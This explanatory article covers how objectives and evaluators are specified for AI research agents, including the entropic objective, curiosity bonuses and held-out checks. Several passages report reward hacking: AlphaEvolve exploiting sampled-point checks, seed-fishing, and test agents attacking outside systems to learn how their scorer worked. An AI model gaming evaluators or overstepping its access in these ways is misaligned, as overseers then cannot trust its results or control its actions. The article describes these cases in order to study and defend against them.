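# Specifying objectives for AI systems that do open-ended research

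## Objectives, evaluators and research agents

In artificial intelligence, an *objective* is the quantity or criterion that ranks a system's outputs or actions and that search or training optimizes. Most engineering objectives can be stated in a line, such as winning a game, predicting the next word or cutting the running time. Objectives for open-ended research are harder to specify because the research seeks knowledge that nobody has yet, sometimes in a field that doesn't exist yet, so there is no finished answer to score outputs against.

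The difficulty became practical once laboratories started to build *research agents*, AI systems that choose and run research steps (hypotheses, experiments, analyses) with little human direction. Whoever builds such a system has to decide what it should try to increase. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented an "AI scientist" that it claimed could do every task involved in writing a scientific paper. In March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, Sakana reported in *Nature* that the system had written a paper good enough to pass the first round of peer review for a leading AI conference, where almost a third of the human-written papers failed.

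### What people want, write down and measure

Suppose a company wants sorting software that feels fast to its customers. It instructs an AI system to minimise average running time, and that instruction is the objective. The *evaluator* is the procedure that assigns the score, here a script that times each candidate program on fifty test lists. Simulators, proof checkers, trained models and people can also be evaluators. The time on those fifty lists is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the company wants. *Reward hacking* means improving the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. An example would be a program that recognises the fifty lists and prints stored answers.

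Two families of methods use an objective to improve results. *Search* looks for a candidate *x* with a high score *f(x)*. It generates candidates, scores them and uses the scores to decide which ones to keep or vary; it might time ten thousand variants of the sorting routine and return the fastest. *Reinforcement learning* changes the system that produces the candidates. It adjusts a model's weights *θ* (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to increase the expected reward E[*R*] when the model acts, by making rewarded actions more likely. A model that gets a point for every correct, fast routine gradually writes better ones. Anything the company wanted but left out of the score has no effect on either method.

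AI laboratories now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Hindustan Times describes as giving models tasks with objectively correct answers and rewarding success. Mathematics suits this method well because it has an unusually strict evaluator. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, has a small piece of code called the kernel that checks from basic logical axioms that an argument has no gaps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

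Even with an evaluator that strict, what people want, what they write down and what they measure can differ. The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who worked with its model Claude, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean. The written target was the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and the measurement was whether the checkers accepted the code as a proof of that statement. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the Lean community blog. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

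Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians hoped that a proof would give them ideas they could use elsewhere. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford said, in a remark that Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* repeats from the New York Times. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out. The proof may still yield such ideas, but a kernel's check would give the same result even if it never did.

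An evaluator can also check something other than the written target. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does capture a solution, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the result, but readers could not rely on the Lean proof as a check on the paper.

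Proof checking in Lean, which has no counterpart in medicine or materials science, is quickly becoming practical for more mathematics. In early September, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. By November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company said it could do the same job in 30 hours.

### The research loop

Most research agents that work towards a score repeatedly propose a change, run it, score it, and then keep or discard it. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) calls this pattern "autoresearch" and credits it to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) spells it out as an algorithm for designing neural networks. The agent first reads a log of everything it has tried. It then proposes a hypothesis that changes a single variable, and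 before the run it writes down its motivation, the relevant literature, the exact change and the computing budget. It submits one experiment and extracts one primary metric from the results. If the metric beats that of the current best version, the "champion", the agent keeps the change and the new version becomes the champion. Otherwise the agent reverts the change. The system runs only one experiment at a time, since parallel runs would make it harder to tell which change caused which effect.

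Loops like this depend on a single score, which leaves them open to ordinary forms of reward hacking. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* lists two: changing the random seed until a run gets lucky, and narrowing the data used for validation. A proxy metric can also stop tracking the real target without any such trick. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a system called A-Evolve-Training that ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks with no human in the loop. It placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, its candidates were setting record highs on the internal development metric while performance on the external target did not improve. The system detected the divergence and changed its search policy, which the plain keep-or-discard rule would not have done.

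Sometimes a score is accurate but too coarse to tell candidates apart. In the runs that *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) examines, almost every serious candidate scored within noise of the baseline. One kind of candidate had the best overall score but failed a test on a particular region of the problem, while another kind repaired one region and damaged a second. Distinguishing these cases required a further audit.

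In a loop of this kind, the language model can stay fixed throughout while progress accumulates outside it, in the champion and the log. A *continual-learning agent* keeps changing its own knowledge or weights from experience, with no final training phase. This affects evaluation and testing as well as the quality of its proposals. Scores on an objective that refers only to the outside world, such as seconds of running time, stay comparable from month to month, but scores that depend on the agent's own knowledge do not. If the agent is rewarded for surprise, for example, the same experiment earns less the second time because the agent has learned from the first. If the evaluator is a trained model that also keeps learning, the standard of evaluation changes along with the agent. People also can't test the agent once and then trust it to stay the same, because it never reaches a final version.

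### Tasks with a target and questions without one

"Make this code faster" is an easy request to put through the loop because anyone can time the code and see a 3% gain, and the agent can tell at every step whether it is getting closer. "Why does this method work?" has no comparable measure. Two explanations may both fit the data even though one is deep and the other only restates the question, and a half-right explanation doesn't earn half the score. Part of the question can be scored, for instance by using each explanation to predict what happens when an engineer removes a component of the method. That helps, though a large enough statistical model might predict the outcome well without explaining anything.

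*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from published research. Thirty are "target-anchored optimization" tasks, in which the agent has a human record to beat or a metric to compute. The other seventy are "open-ended discovery" tasks, in which the agent is given what earlier work had established and the anomaly it left open, but not the paper's conclusion. In these tasks, the environment gives the agent no feedback on whether it is making progress.

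The split between target-anchored and open-ended tasks followed the kind of contribution each paper made. Every target-anchored task was an incremental advance, a correction of a method or an extension to a new regime. Papers that found a mechanism, reconciled conflicting results, overturned a consensus or established a scaling relation appeared only among the open-ended tasks. This is weak evidence about science at large, because there were only 100 tasks and the two groups were selected in different ways. Still, it suggests that a research programme built only around computable targets would leave out much of what scientists value most.

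Fei and colleagues needed a different evaluator for the open-ended tasks, so they judged the rigour and self-consistency of the agent's process. A judging agent reads the logs, code and data as well as the final report. In a check on 50 runs, it agreed with human experts on 92% of its decisions about specific failures. Process is also a proxy, because a careful study can find nothing worth knowing. Even these seventy tasks are less open-ended than research can be, because human scientists had already found each question, thought it worth asking and published an answer.

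AI systems solved many problems posed by people in 2026, most visibly in mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first result described in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed in September, and on 6 October the company published a large batch of results on open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says these results used, on average, computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the batch, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model, while Understanding AI reports 706 results. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of everything attempted; 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, and OpenAI withdrew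 three proofs within days. Later that month, it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, has a consistent foundation. A committee of five outside physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied, though Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that the second half of the problem, the "mass gap", remains open. The Riemann proof followed on 20 November, with Alpöge choosing the approach and Claude supplying key steps.

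A preprint from the same autumn may have answered a question outside its stated subject. OpenAI posted the long preprint, on how fast a computer can multiply matrices, on 24 November. Two outside readers, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT, noticed that an intermediate step also appeared to settle how large a logic circuit must be to tell whether a list contains duplicates. For circuits of this general type, researchers had previously proved only lower bounds that grow linearly with the length *n* of the list. The step gives a lower bound of *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates for some positive constant *a*, which grows faster. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Zamir thinks this may matter more than the main theorem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that specialists had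 yet to confirm the circuit result in early December, and that the Lean code covered only part of the matrix result. If the circuit result holds, an evaluator that assessed only the matrix result would have treated it as an ordinary step in the proof.

The central question is what a research system should try to increase when its most valuable results may be ones nobody asked for and nobody could have described beforehand.

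### A test case: Maxwell's theory and radio

One hard test case for any proposed answer is a hypothetical AI system around 1855 that has every measurement of electricity and magnetism made by then. Physicists of the time had one law for the force between charges, others for the forces between currents, and Michael Faraday's finding that a changing magnetic field drives a current in a wire. Over the following decade, James Clerk Maxwell built a single theory of the electromagnetic field. He added an effect that no experimental result required, in which a changing electric field produces magnetism just as a current does. With this effect included, the equations allow waves that travel through empty space at a speed of 1/√(μ₀ε₀), where the two constants come from purely electrical and magnetic measurements. This speed agreed closely with the speed of light.

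Maxwell's 1865 paper used twenty equations. In the 1880s, Oliver Heaviside reduced them to the four that students learn today, although Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* credits the compact set to Maxwell. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected electromagnetic waves in the late 1880s. Radio, which nobody was looking for in 1855, followed in the 1890s.

Asimov Press argues that a system trained on the electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly and would never have found radio. No one has run that experiment, but the claim is plausible because Maxwell's extra term was far too small to notice in the slow circuits of the 1850s. A system scored on prediction error would have gained almost nothing by adding it. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch found a clue in the same decade, when they measured the ratio between two units of charge and got a value near the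 speed of light. But if the system's objective covered only electrical measurements, treating that match as a coincidence would not have hurt its score.

An objective that passes this test has to rank Maxwell's theory above the patchwork of older laws before any experiment favours it, and it has to motivate a person or an AI system to try to produce the waves the theory predicts. It has to do both in terms available in 1855, since anyone can write a criterion that picks out Maxwell's theory in hindsight. It also should not rate every elegant theory of the period equally highly. In 1867, for example, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an elegant and ambitious but incorrect theory that atoms are knotted vortices in the ether.

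## Discovery as beating a known score

One way to set a target for an unknown answer is to require that it beat the best known answer. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) defines this formally. Let *R(s)* be the reward that the evaluator assigns to a candidate solution *s*, such as a program or a mathematical construction, and let *r₀* be the highest reward of any known solution. A discovery occurs when a search finds an *s* with *R(s)* > *r₀*, and a larger difference makes the discovery more significant. If nobody has a solution yet, *r₀* is the reward of an empty answer.

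Maxwell's theory would barely count as a discovery under this definition if the reward were accuracy on the measurements available in 1855. The definition suits problems where people want the better score itself, such as finding a faster program or a tighter bound on a constant. In those problems, nobody has to describe the winning candidate in advance, as long as the evaluator can score it.

The part about significance is weaker, because the size of a margin depends on the scale. Suppose one engineer cuts a program's running time from 2,000 to 1,000 microseconds and another cuts it from 1,000 to 500. Both count as discoveries whether the score is the running time or one divided by it, but the scale changes which gain is larger. In microseconds, the first gain is twice the second. With one divided by the running time, which is how Yuksekgonul and colleagues score such programs, the second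 is twice the first.

### Why the average is the wrong target

Standard reinforcement learning increases the expected reward, E[*R*]. This makes sense for a model that will do the same job thousands of times, where every failure matters. A search for a record needs only one excellent candidate and can throw the rest away.

Suppose the current record is 1, and compare two policies (a policy is a model's rule for producing its outputs). Policy A always produces a candidate that scores 1. Policy B scores 2 with probability 0.01 and otherwise scores 0. The average score is 1 for A and 0.02 for B, so training on expected reward favours A. But A can never beat the record, while a hundred attempts with B have a 63% chance of beating it, and five hundred have a chance above 99%.

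Yuksekgonul and colleagues replace the average with an *entropic objective*:

*J*(β) = log E[exp(β*R*)]

The exponential makes high rewards count more than proportionally toward the average, and the positive number β controls how much more. For policy A, exp(β*R*) is always exp(β), so *J* = β. For policy B, *J* = log(0.01·exp(2β) + 0.99). B therefore ranks above A when 0.01·exp(2β) + 0.99 > exp(β). With *x* = exp(β), this becomes (*x* − 1)(*x* − 99) > 0, which holds when β exceeds ln 99, or about 4.6. At β = 5, *J* is 5 for A and about 5.4 for B.

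When β is very small, exp(β*R*) is close to 1 + β*R*, so *J* is close to βE[*R*] and ranks policies by their average reward. When β is very large, *J*/β approaches the best score the policy can produce, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. In that limit, the probability of reaching the best score no longer affects the ranking, so a policy that scored 2 once in a trillion attempts would tie with B, even though it would take far too many attempts to be useful in practice.

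During training, the objective determines how strongly each attempt changes the model. Each attempt is weighted by exp(β*R*)/E[exp(β*R*)], which averages 1. With policy B and β = 5, a success has a weight of about 100 and a failure about 0.005. The training rule subtracts 1 from each weight, so it makes the rare success much more likely and each failure slightly less likely.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no fixed β that worked well across tasks. Early in a run, a few attempts may be far better than the others, and with a large β they dominate the update and make training unstable. Late in a run, the differences are small. If the record for a program is 2,000 microseconds, getting to 1,900 may take a breakthrough, but the inverse running times differ by only about 5%. The researchers therefore reset β for each group of attempts so that the weights always have the same Kullback–Leibler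 divergence from uniform, ln 2, which is the divergence produced by discarding half the group and weighting the other half equally. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive one, leaves the update unchanged, so the choice of units matters less.

The entropic objective does not include the record *r₀*. An objective that followed the definition literally would maximise the probability that *R* > *r₀*, which is 0 for policy A and 0.01 for policy B. Every attempt below the record would then score zero, so the model would have nothing to learn from until it broke the record. With the entropic objective, the model also learns from near misses, provided that the evaluator scores them higher than bad attempts.

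### TTT-Discover

The best-known earlier system for this kind of search is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. It keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to write variations on the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator. The language model stays fixed. TTT-Discover (for "test-time training to discover"), from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, also trains the model on its own attempts at the single problem it is trying to solve.

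A run starts with a buffer that holds an empty or simple solution. In each round, the algorithm picks eight solutions from the buffer as starting points, and the model makes 64 attempts to improve each one. The evaluator scores all 512 attempts. The algorithm then adds the better ones to the buffer and updates the model's weights once with the entropic objective. After 50 rounds and 25,600 attempts, it returns the best solution from the whole run, so the final model's average performance doesn't matter.

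The choice of starting points has to balance solutions that look good now against solutions the search has neglected. The algorithm ranks each stored solution *s* by

*Q(s)* + *c*·*P(s)*·√(1 + *T*)/(1 + *n(s)*)

where *Q(s)* is the best reward reached so far in an attempt that started from *s*. *P(s)* is larger for solutions that rank higher in the buffer, *n(s)* counts how often the search has already built on *s* or its descendants, *T* is the total number of expansions, and *c* sets the weight of exploration. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system for chess and Go, uses a similar rule with the average result in place of the best one. The change has the same motive as the change of objective, since one excellent descendant is enough.

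Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at about $500 per run. One of the problems comes from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size so that, when each number in the second set is subtracted from each number in the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces no difference more than once. As *n* grows, the smallest achievable count for the most common difference, divided by *n*, approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown, and a good construction proves an upper bound on it.

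The two autocorrelation inequalities in the table also concern unknown constants that a construction can bound. TriMul is a matrix operation used in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and AtCoder runs programming contests. The denoising task removes measurement noise from counts of gene activity in single cells. The fourth column shows the best of 25,600 independent samples from the same model without any training.

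| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
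| AtCoder geometry contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder scheduling contest (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Single-cell denoising, blood cells (higher) | 0.64 | none | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set a record in every row except the second autocorrelation inequality. It tied the best known results for packing circles into a square and failed to beat the best human on a second chip-programming task. Plain sampling beat AlphaEvolve's bound on the Erdős problem, which would also count as a discovery under the definition above. On TriMul, plain sampling produced a program almost four times slower than the best human one.

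Removing parts of the method on TriMul gives some idea of how much the objective contributed. The full version's best program ran in 1,203 microseconds on the team's own evaluator, beating the human record. Changing only the objective, from entropic to expected reward, gave a best time of 1,986 microseconds, well behind the record. Keeping the entropic objective but starting every attempt from scratch gave 5,274 microseconds. The entropic objective was therefore needed to beat the record in these runs, but building on earlier solutions accounted for more of the total gain. The comparison covers only one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that further tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

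### Adding a curiosity bonus

An objective that weights the best attempts so heavily can narrow the search too soon. The model may stop trying a direction that scores poorly at first but might score well after a few more steps. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reward to counter this.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its internal state changes with each one. CURIO trains a small extra network to predict the next internal state from the current state and the chosen token. The language model gets a bonus when the prediction error is large, but only where it chose a token other than its most likely one. CURIO adds the bonus to the task's training signal with a weight that shrinks over the run. The evaluator still determines which candidate is best.

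Feng and colleagues compared CURIO with the same training procedure without the bonus, using Qwen3 models of three sizes and averaging three runs for each setting. CURIO's average was better on five of the six mathematical tasks and tied on circle packing, where both versions reached the best known value. Most of the gains were small. With the largest model, the Erdős bound fell from 0.380918 to 0.380880, while the score on a task about Hadamard matrices (square grids of +1s and −1s) rose from 0.785 to 0.928. CURIO also improved the denoising scores at every model size.

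These results are weak evidence that the bonus helps search. Feng and colleagues did not report the variation between runs or show that the differences are statistically significant. For most tasks, they chose the bonus weight from trials on those same tasks, which favours CURIO. The largest weight they tried did worse than no bonus on some of those tasks. On the Erdős problem and the first two autocorrelation inequalities, CURIO's averages fall just short of the records in the table above, though TTT-Discover used a different model for its results there.

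It is also unclear whether the bonus produced more varied ideas. CURIO's programs differed more from one another on a measure that compares length, number of lines and sets of characters, but two programs could differ on all of these and still use the same mathematics. The prediction error concerns the model's own internal states, so a high value doesn't mean the model has tried anything mathematically unusual.

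### How optimisers exploit evaluators

A search that makes thousands of attempts to raise a score will also find mistakes in the scoring. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on several. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem.

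Some cheating was possible because the evaluator checked only selected points for a requirement that should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must be positive for every *x* between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function cos(2000π*x*) equals 1 at every tested point and −1 halfway between neighbouring points, so it passes every check despite violating the requirement. An optimiser can find this flaw without understanding it, because the search keeps functions with hidden dips if they score better.

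Georgiev and colleagues found another weakness in evaluators that relied on cheap, unreliable language models. When such a model wrongly approves an answer, the search counts that answer as progress and produces more like it.

AlphaEvolve's search method makes it more important that the evaluator is reliable. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, it evolves programs that search for constructions. Each program might get 100 seconds, during which it can try millions of candidates, and its score is that of the best one it finds. This gets more out of each call to an expensive language model, but it also means that a single faulty check may be applied to millions of candidates.

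Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but others have found it much harder. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve searches for a quantity that should fall as a geometric procedure advances. The most time-consuming part was adjusting the scoring rules until they matched the mathematical goal, for example by requiring an immediate fall only after the geometry had improved. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. Much of the difference may be because Georgiev and colleagues mostly chose problems that already had a natural quantity to improve.

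Agents that can use a computer freely may also target the evaluator. In July 2026, agents attacked outside systems while being tested, and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

A candidate can also follow every rule and still be of limited use. The organisers of the TriMul competition noted that TTT-Discover's program stores some values at reduced precision. The competition's rules allow this, but it might cause numerical problems in full-scale use. Eric Sun, an MIT biologist who reviewed the denoising result, warned that better scores on such tasks may not lead to new biological insight.

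### Separate evaluators for search and for acceptance

A standard defence is to use one evaluator during the search and hold back another. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a research agent called Arbor. The agent can use feedback from a *development evaluator* without limit. A *held-out evaluator* applies the same objective to different cases, and Arbor adds a change to its current best version only if the change improves the held-out score.

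In one experiment, agents tried to improve the software around an AI system that solves command-line tasks. Jin and colleagues gave them 36 tasks for development and held out another 53. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the development score from 58.3% to 75.0%, or about six more tasks solved, which was the best result of any agent. Its held-out score rose only from 69.8% to 71.7%, or about one more task. Arbor scored lower in development (72.2%) but higher on the held-out tasks (77.4%).

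The Claude Code result is clear evidence that development scores can mislead. The comparison between the two agents is weaker evidence, because Arbor leads by only three tasks on the held-out set. Arbor also uses the held-out evaluator to decide whether to accept each change. Each decision reveals a little about the held-out tasks, and accepting only changes that score well on them can inflate the final score. An unbiased score would require a third set of tasks that wasn't used in those decisions.

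TTT-Discover's results include similar checks. The denoising program was developed by training on pancreas cells, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues report its performance on two other datasets. The TriMul search measured speed only on H100 chips, yet the resulting program took less than half as long as the best human one on the older A100. A mathematical bound needs no held-out cases, since a valid construction proves it. But the validity check has to be exact. A second evaluator with the same gap between test points would accept the same false solution.

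Held-out evaluators also measure the same objective as the development evaluator. In the sorting example, testing on new lists would expose a program that had stored the answers, but it would not show whether customers find the software faster.

In drug design, the decisive test is a laboratory experiment, and researchers can run only a few. In *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025) therefore seek several good candidates instead of one. Given a proxy score Φ, their goal is to choose *k* candidates that maximize the average of exp(Φ), with every pair more than a set distance apart. If the proxy is wrong about one family of molecules, another family may still work.

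Seeking variety can also lower the quality of the candidates. One popular approach samples candidates in proportion to exp(βΦ), and in a large space the many mediocre candidates can together outweigh the good ones. If one molecule has a weight of 20,000 and a million others have a weight of 1 each, the sampler picks the best molecule only about 2% of the time. Jiralerspong and colleagues propose a method that favors high scores more strongly while keeping the candidates distinct. In their tests, it found better sets than the methods they compared it with.

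### What the definition takes for granted

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the goal of systems like AlphaEvolve as finding the program *p* in a set *P* that maximises a score *V(p)*, and notes that this limits science to domains that have evaluators. TTT-Discover is even more limited because it needs a reward that varies continuously, so it can't yet work on a problem whose only feedback is "proved" or "not proved".

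People can still learn something that the score did not measure by studying a high-scoring construction. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's answer to the Nikodym problem, in geometry, inspired a separate paper by their co-author Terence Tao. The evaluator had rated the construction's size, while Tao recognised that the idea behind it was worth pursuing. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) likewise leaves the mathematician to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics, interpret the constructions and supply the general proof.

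Trying to beat a known score requires a problem, a space of candidates and a score from the start. Erdős posed the minimum overlap problem, for example, in 1955. Peter Swinnerton-Dyer later showed that simple step functions could be used to prove upper bounds on the constant in the problem, so the step functions became the candidates and the upper bound became the score. TTT-Discover lowered that bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The constant is still unknown, and the lower bound that Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite is 0.379005. Some systems relax these requirements, such as SAGA, which revises its own scores, and novelty search, which has no target score.

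## What counts as new knowledge and as a new field

A system that does research could aim for a better score on a known problem, a new fact, a new explanation, a new concept or a new field. The history of cholera illustrates each. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths across London and discovered a new fact, that more of them occurred on low ground. A formula that predicted the deaths more accurately from elevation would have scored better on a known problem. Farr blamed noxious vapours that collected in low places, while John Snow offered a new explanation, that people caught the disease from contaminated water. The idea that a particular microbe causes each disease like cholera was a new concept, and bacteriology became a new field.

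A system can make progress on one of these aims without making progress on the next. Asimov Press explains that the signal Farr found was real, because the low-lying districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. But he had organised his data around air quality, so a model trained on his records could have found subtler and subtler correlations without finding the cause.

The aims also differ in how easy they are to check. Comparing two scores takes one subtraction. Checking a new fact means confirming that it is true and that nobody has reported it before, and checking a new explanation means comparing it with its rivals. A concept such as "microbe" is neither true nor false on its own, so people have to judge it by the facts and explanations it lets them state, and most of those come later.

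### Combining, exploring and transforming

The best-known classification of new ideas, by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, separates ideas that are new to the person or program that has them from ideas that are new in history (Boden, 2009, *Computer Models of Creativity*). For example, a family of programs called BACON found Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law in historical data, but most of the programs' results were new only to them.

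Boden describes three ways of producing a new idea. *Combinational creativity* links familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory creativity* searches a *conceptual space*, which is an accepted style of thinking with rules about what can be built in it. *Transformational creativity* changes those rules. Friedrich August Kekulé did this when he proposed that benzene is a ring, which broke the rule that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. Chemists then spent many years exploring the aromatic compounds that this change made possible.

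TTT-Discover and AlphaEvolve mostly explore, since people choose the space of candidates before the search begins. BACON also explored, because its programmers told it to look for mathematical relationships and to try constants and straight lines before ratios and products. Boden notes that the greater achievement of Galileo and his successors was arguably to ask whether mathematics describes observable events.

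Boden also concedes that no sharp line separates exploring from transforming, because even a trivial change of rules allows something that was impossible before. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, distinguishes the rules that define a conceptual space (*R*), the technique a person uses to search it (*T*) and the rules for judging what the search finds (*E*). Boden's transformations change *R*. But a change to *R* might add only one dull idea, while a search that leaves *R* alone might find a brilliant idea that everyone else missed. A person can also reach new ideas that *R* already allowed by changing *T*. An objective that rewarded every change to *R* would therefore often reward the wrong thing.

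Whether a discovery counts as a transformation also depends on when we say the search began. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) points out that the same learning looks like preparation if it happens before the search and like transformation if it happens during it. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) treats transformation as a matter of degree, since biases in a search can keep it out of a region just as hard rules can. *The transformational creativity hypothesis* concludes that the central terms are still too vague to support falsifiable claims.

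In a comment on Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the computer scientist Alan Bundy argues that changing the rules is itself a kind of exploration, in a higher-level space of possible rules. Rugby players explore what the rules allow, while the governing board explores different rules in search of a game that is both attractive and safe. Boden answers a similar argument from Wiggins by saying that exploration keeps the original rules and transformation changes them. Both descriptions can be right, but Bundy's makes a practical problem easier to see. When a computer changes its own rules, a human programmer has nearly always built the higher-level space, and Bundy considers building it the hard part.

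Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, represent a science as a graph, with an arrow from each rule to whatever it depends on. They define a rule's "transformative potential" as the number of other rules that depend on it, directly or indirectly. A system could in principle maximise this number. If rule B depends on rule A, then A's dependents include B and everything that depends on B, so A has a higher number than B. The highest number must therefore belong to an axiom, which depends on nothing else. One of their examples is relativity, where giving up absolute space and time meant changing the formula for momentum from *mv* to *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

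This number measures how much a change could affect, whether the change is good or bad. Replacing an Earth-centred model of the universe with a Moon-centred one would score as highly as replacing it with a Sun-centred one. Schapiro and colleagues use the graph to explain why certain discoveries were so transformative, and leave the criteria for a good change to later work.

A search can also leave its intended space by accident. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex that used an evolutionary algorithm to develop oscillator circuits in real hardware. One circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver, which picked up and modified a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Boden counts this as a transformation, because the team had never considered radio waves as an input. But a score for oscillation can't show that a new kind of sensor has appeared, and anyone who needed a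 circuit that oscillated by itself would have called the result a failure. The team learned what the circuit was doing only by investigating it afterwards.

### What has to be missing before a field exists

*Interfield Theories* (Darden and Maull, 1977) defines a scientific field by its intellectual contents rather than its institutions, and uses genetics as one example.

| Element of a field | In genetics |
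|---|---|
| A central problem | Explaining patterns of inheritance |
| A domain of facts related to the problem | Inherited differences, such as eye colour in fruit flies |
| Explanatory factors and goals, which suggest what a solution should look like | For many early geneticists, a theory based on material units of heredity |
| Techniques and methods | Artificial breeding |
| Sometimes, concepts, laws and theories | Mendel's laws and the theory of the gene |

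A field can exist before it has any theory, so its last row may be empty. The other elements can exist separately for a long time without forming a field. The problem may be an old puzzle, and people may already use the technique for something else. Darden and Maull date the start of a field to when someone recognises a promising way to solve an important problem and begins a line of research. A field therefore exists only once someone has brought the first four elements together in continuing research.

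A problem, facts, a technique and even laws can exist before a field does. Gregor Mendel had all of these when he published his experiments on peas in 1866, but few people took notice until 1900. Darden and Maull allow historians to call such a lone precursor a geneticist in hindsight, even though the field of genetics did not yet exist.

People can more easily give a system a useful objective when the pieces of a new field already exist separately, because they can state the problem in familiar terms and ask the system to try techniques from elsewhere. This is close to Boden's combinational creativity. If nobody has yet identified the central problem, people can't set it as a target. For example, nobody could have set radio as a target in 1855, because nobody knew that there were waves to send.

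Questions that arise in one field but can't be answered there may be a useful guide. Geneticists wanted to know where genes were but couldn't find out from breeding experiments. Cytologists could look inside cells with microscopes. The chromosome theory connected the two fields by placing genes in or on the chromosomes. A research agent could look for such questions before knowing what theory would answer them.

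A field's questions also change as it succeeds. Mendel's laws were first an explanation and later became facts for a deeper theory to explain. Cytologists first asked what the basic units of organisms were, and after the cell theory answered that, they studied the different types of cells and the parts inside them. An agent that kept the field's original objective would have continued working on a solved problem.

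### Standards that scientists share but apply differently

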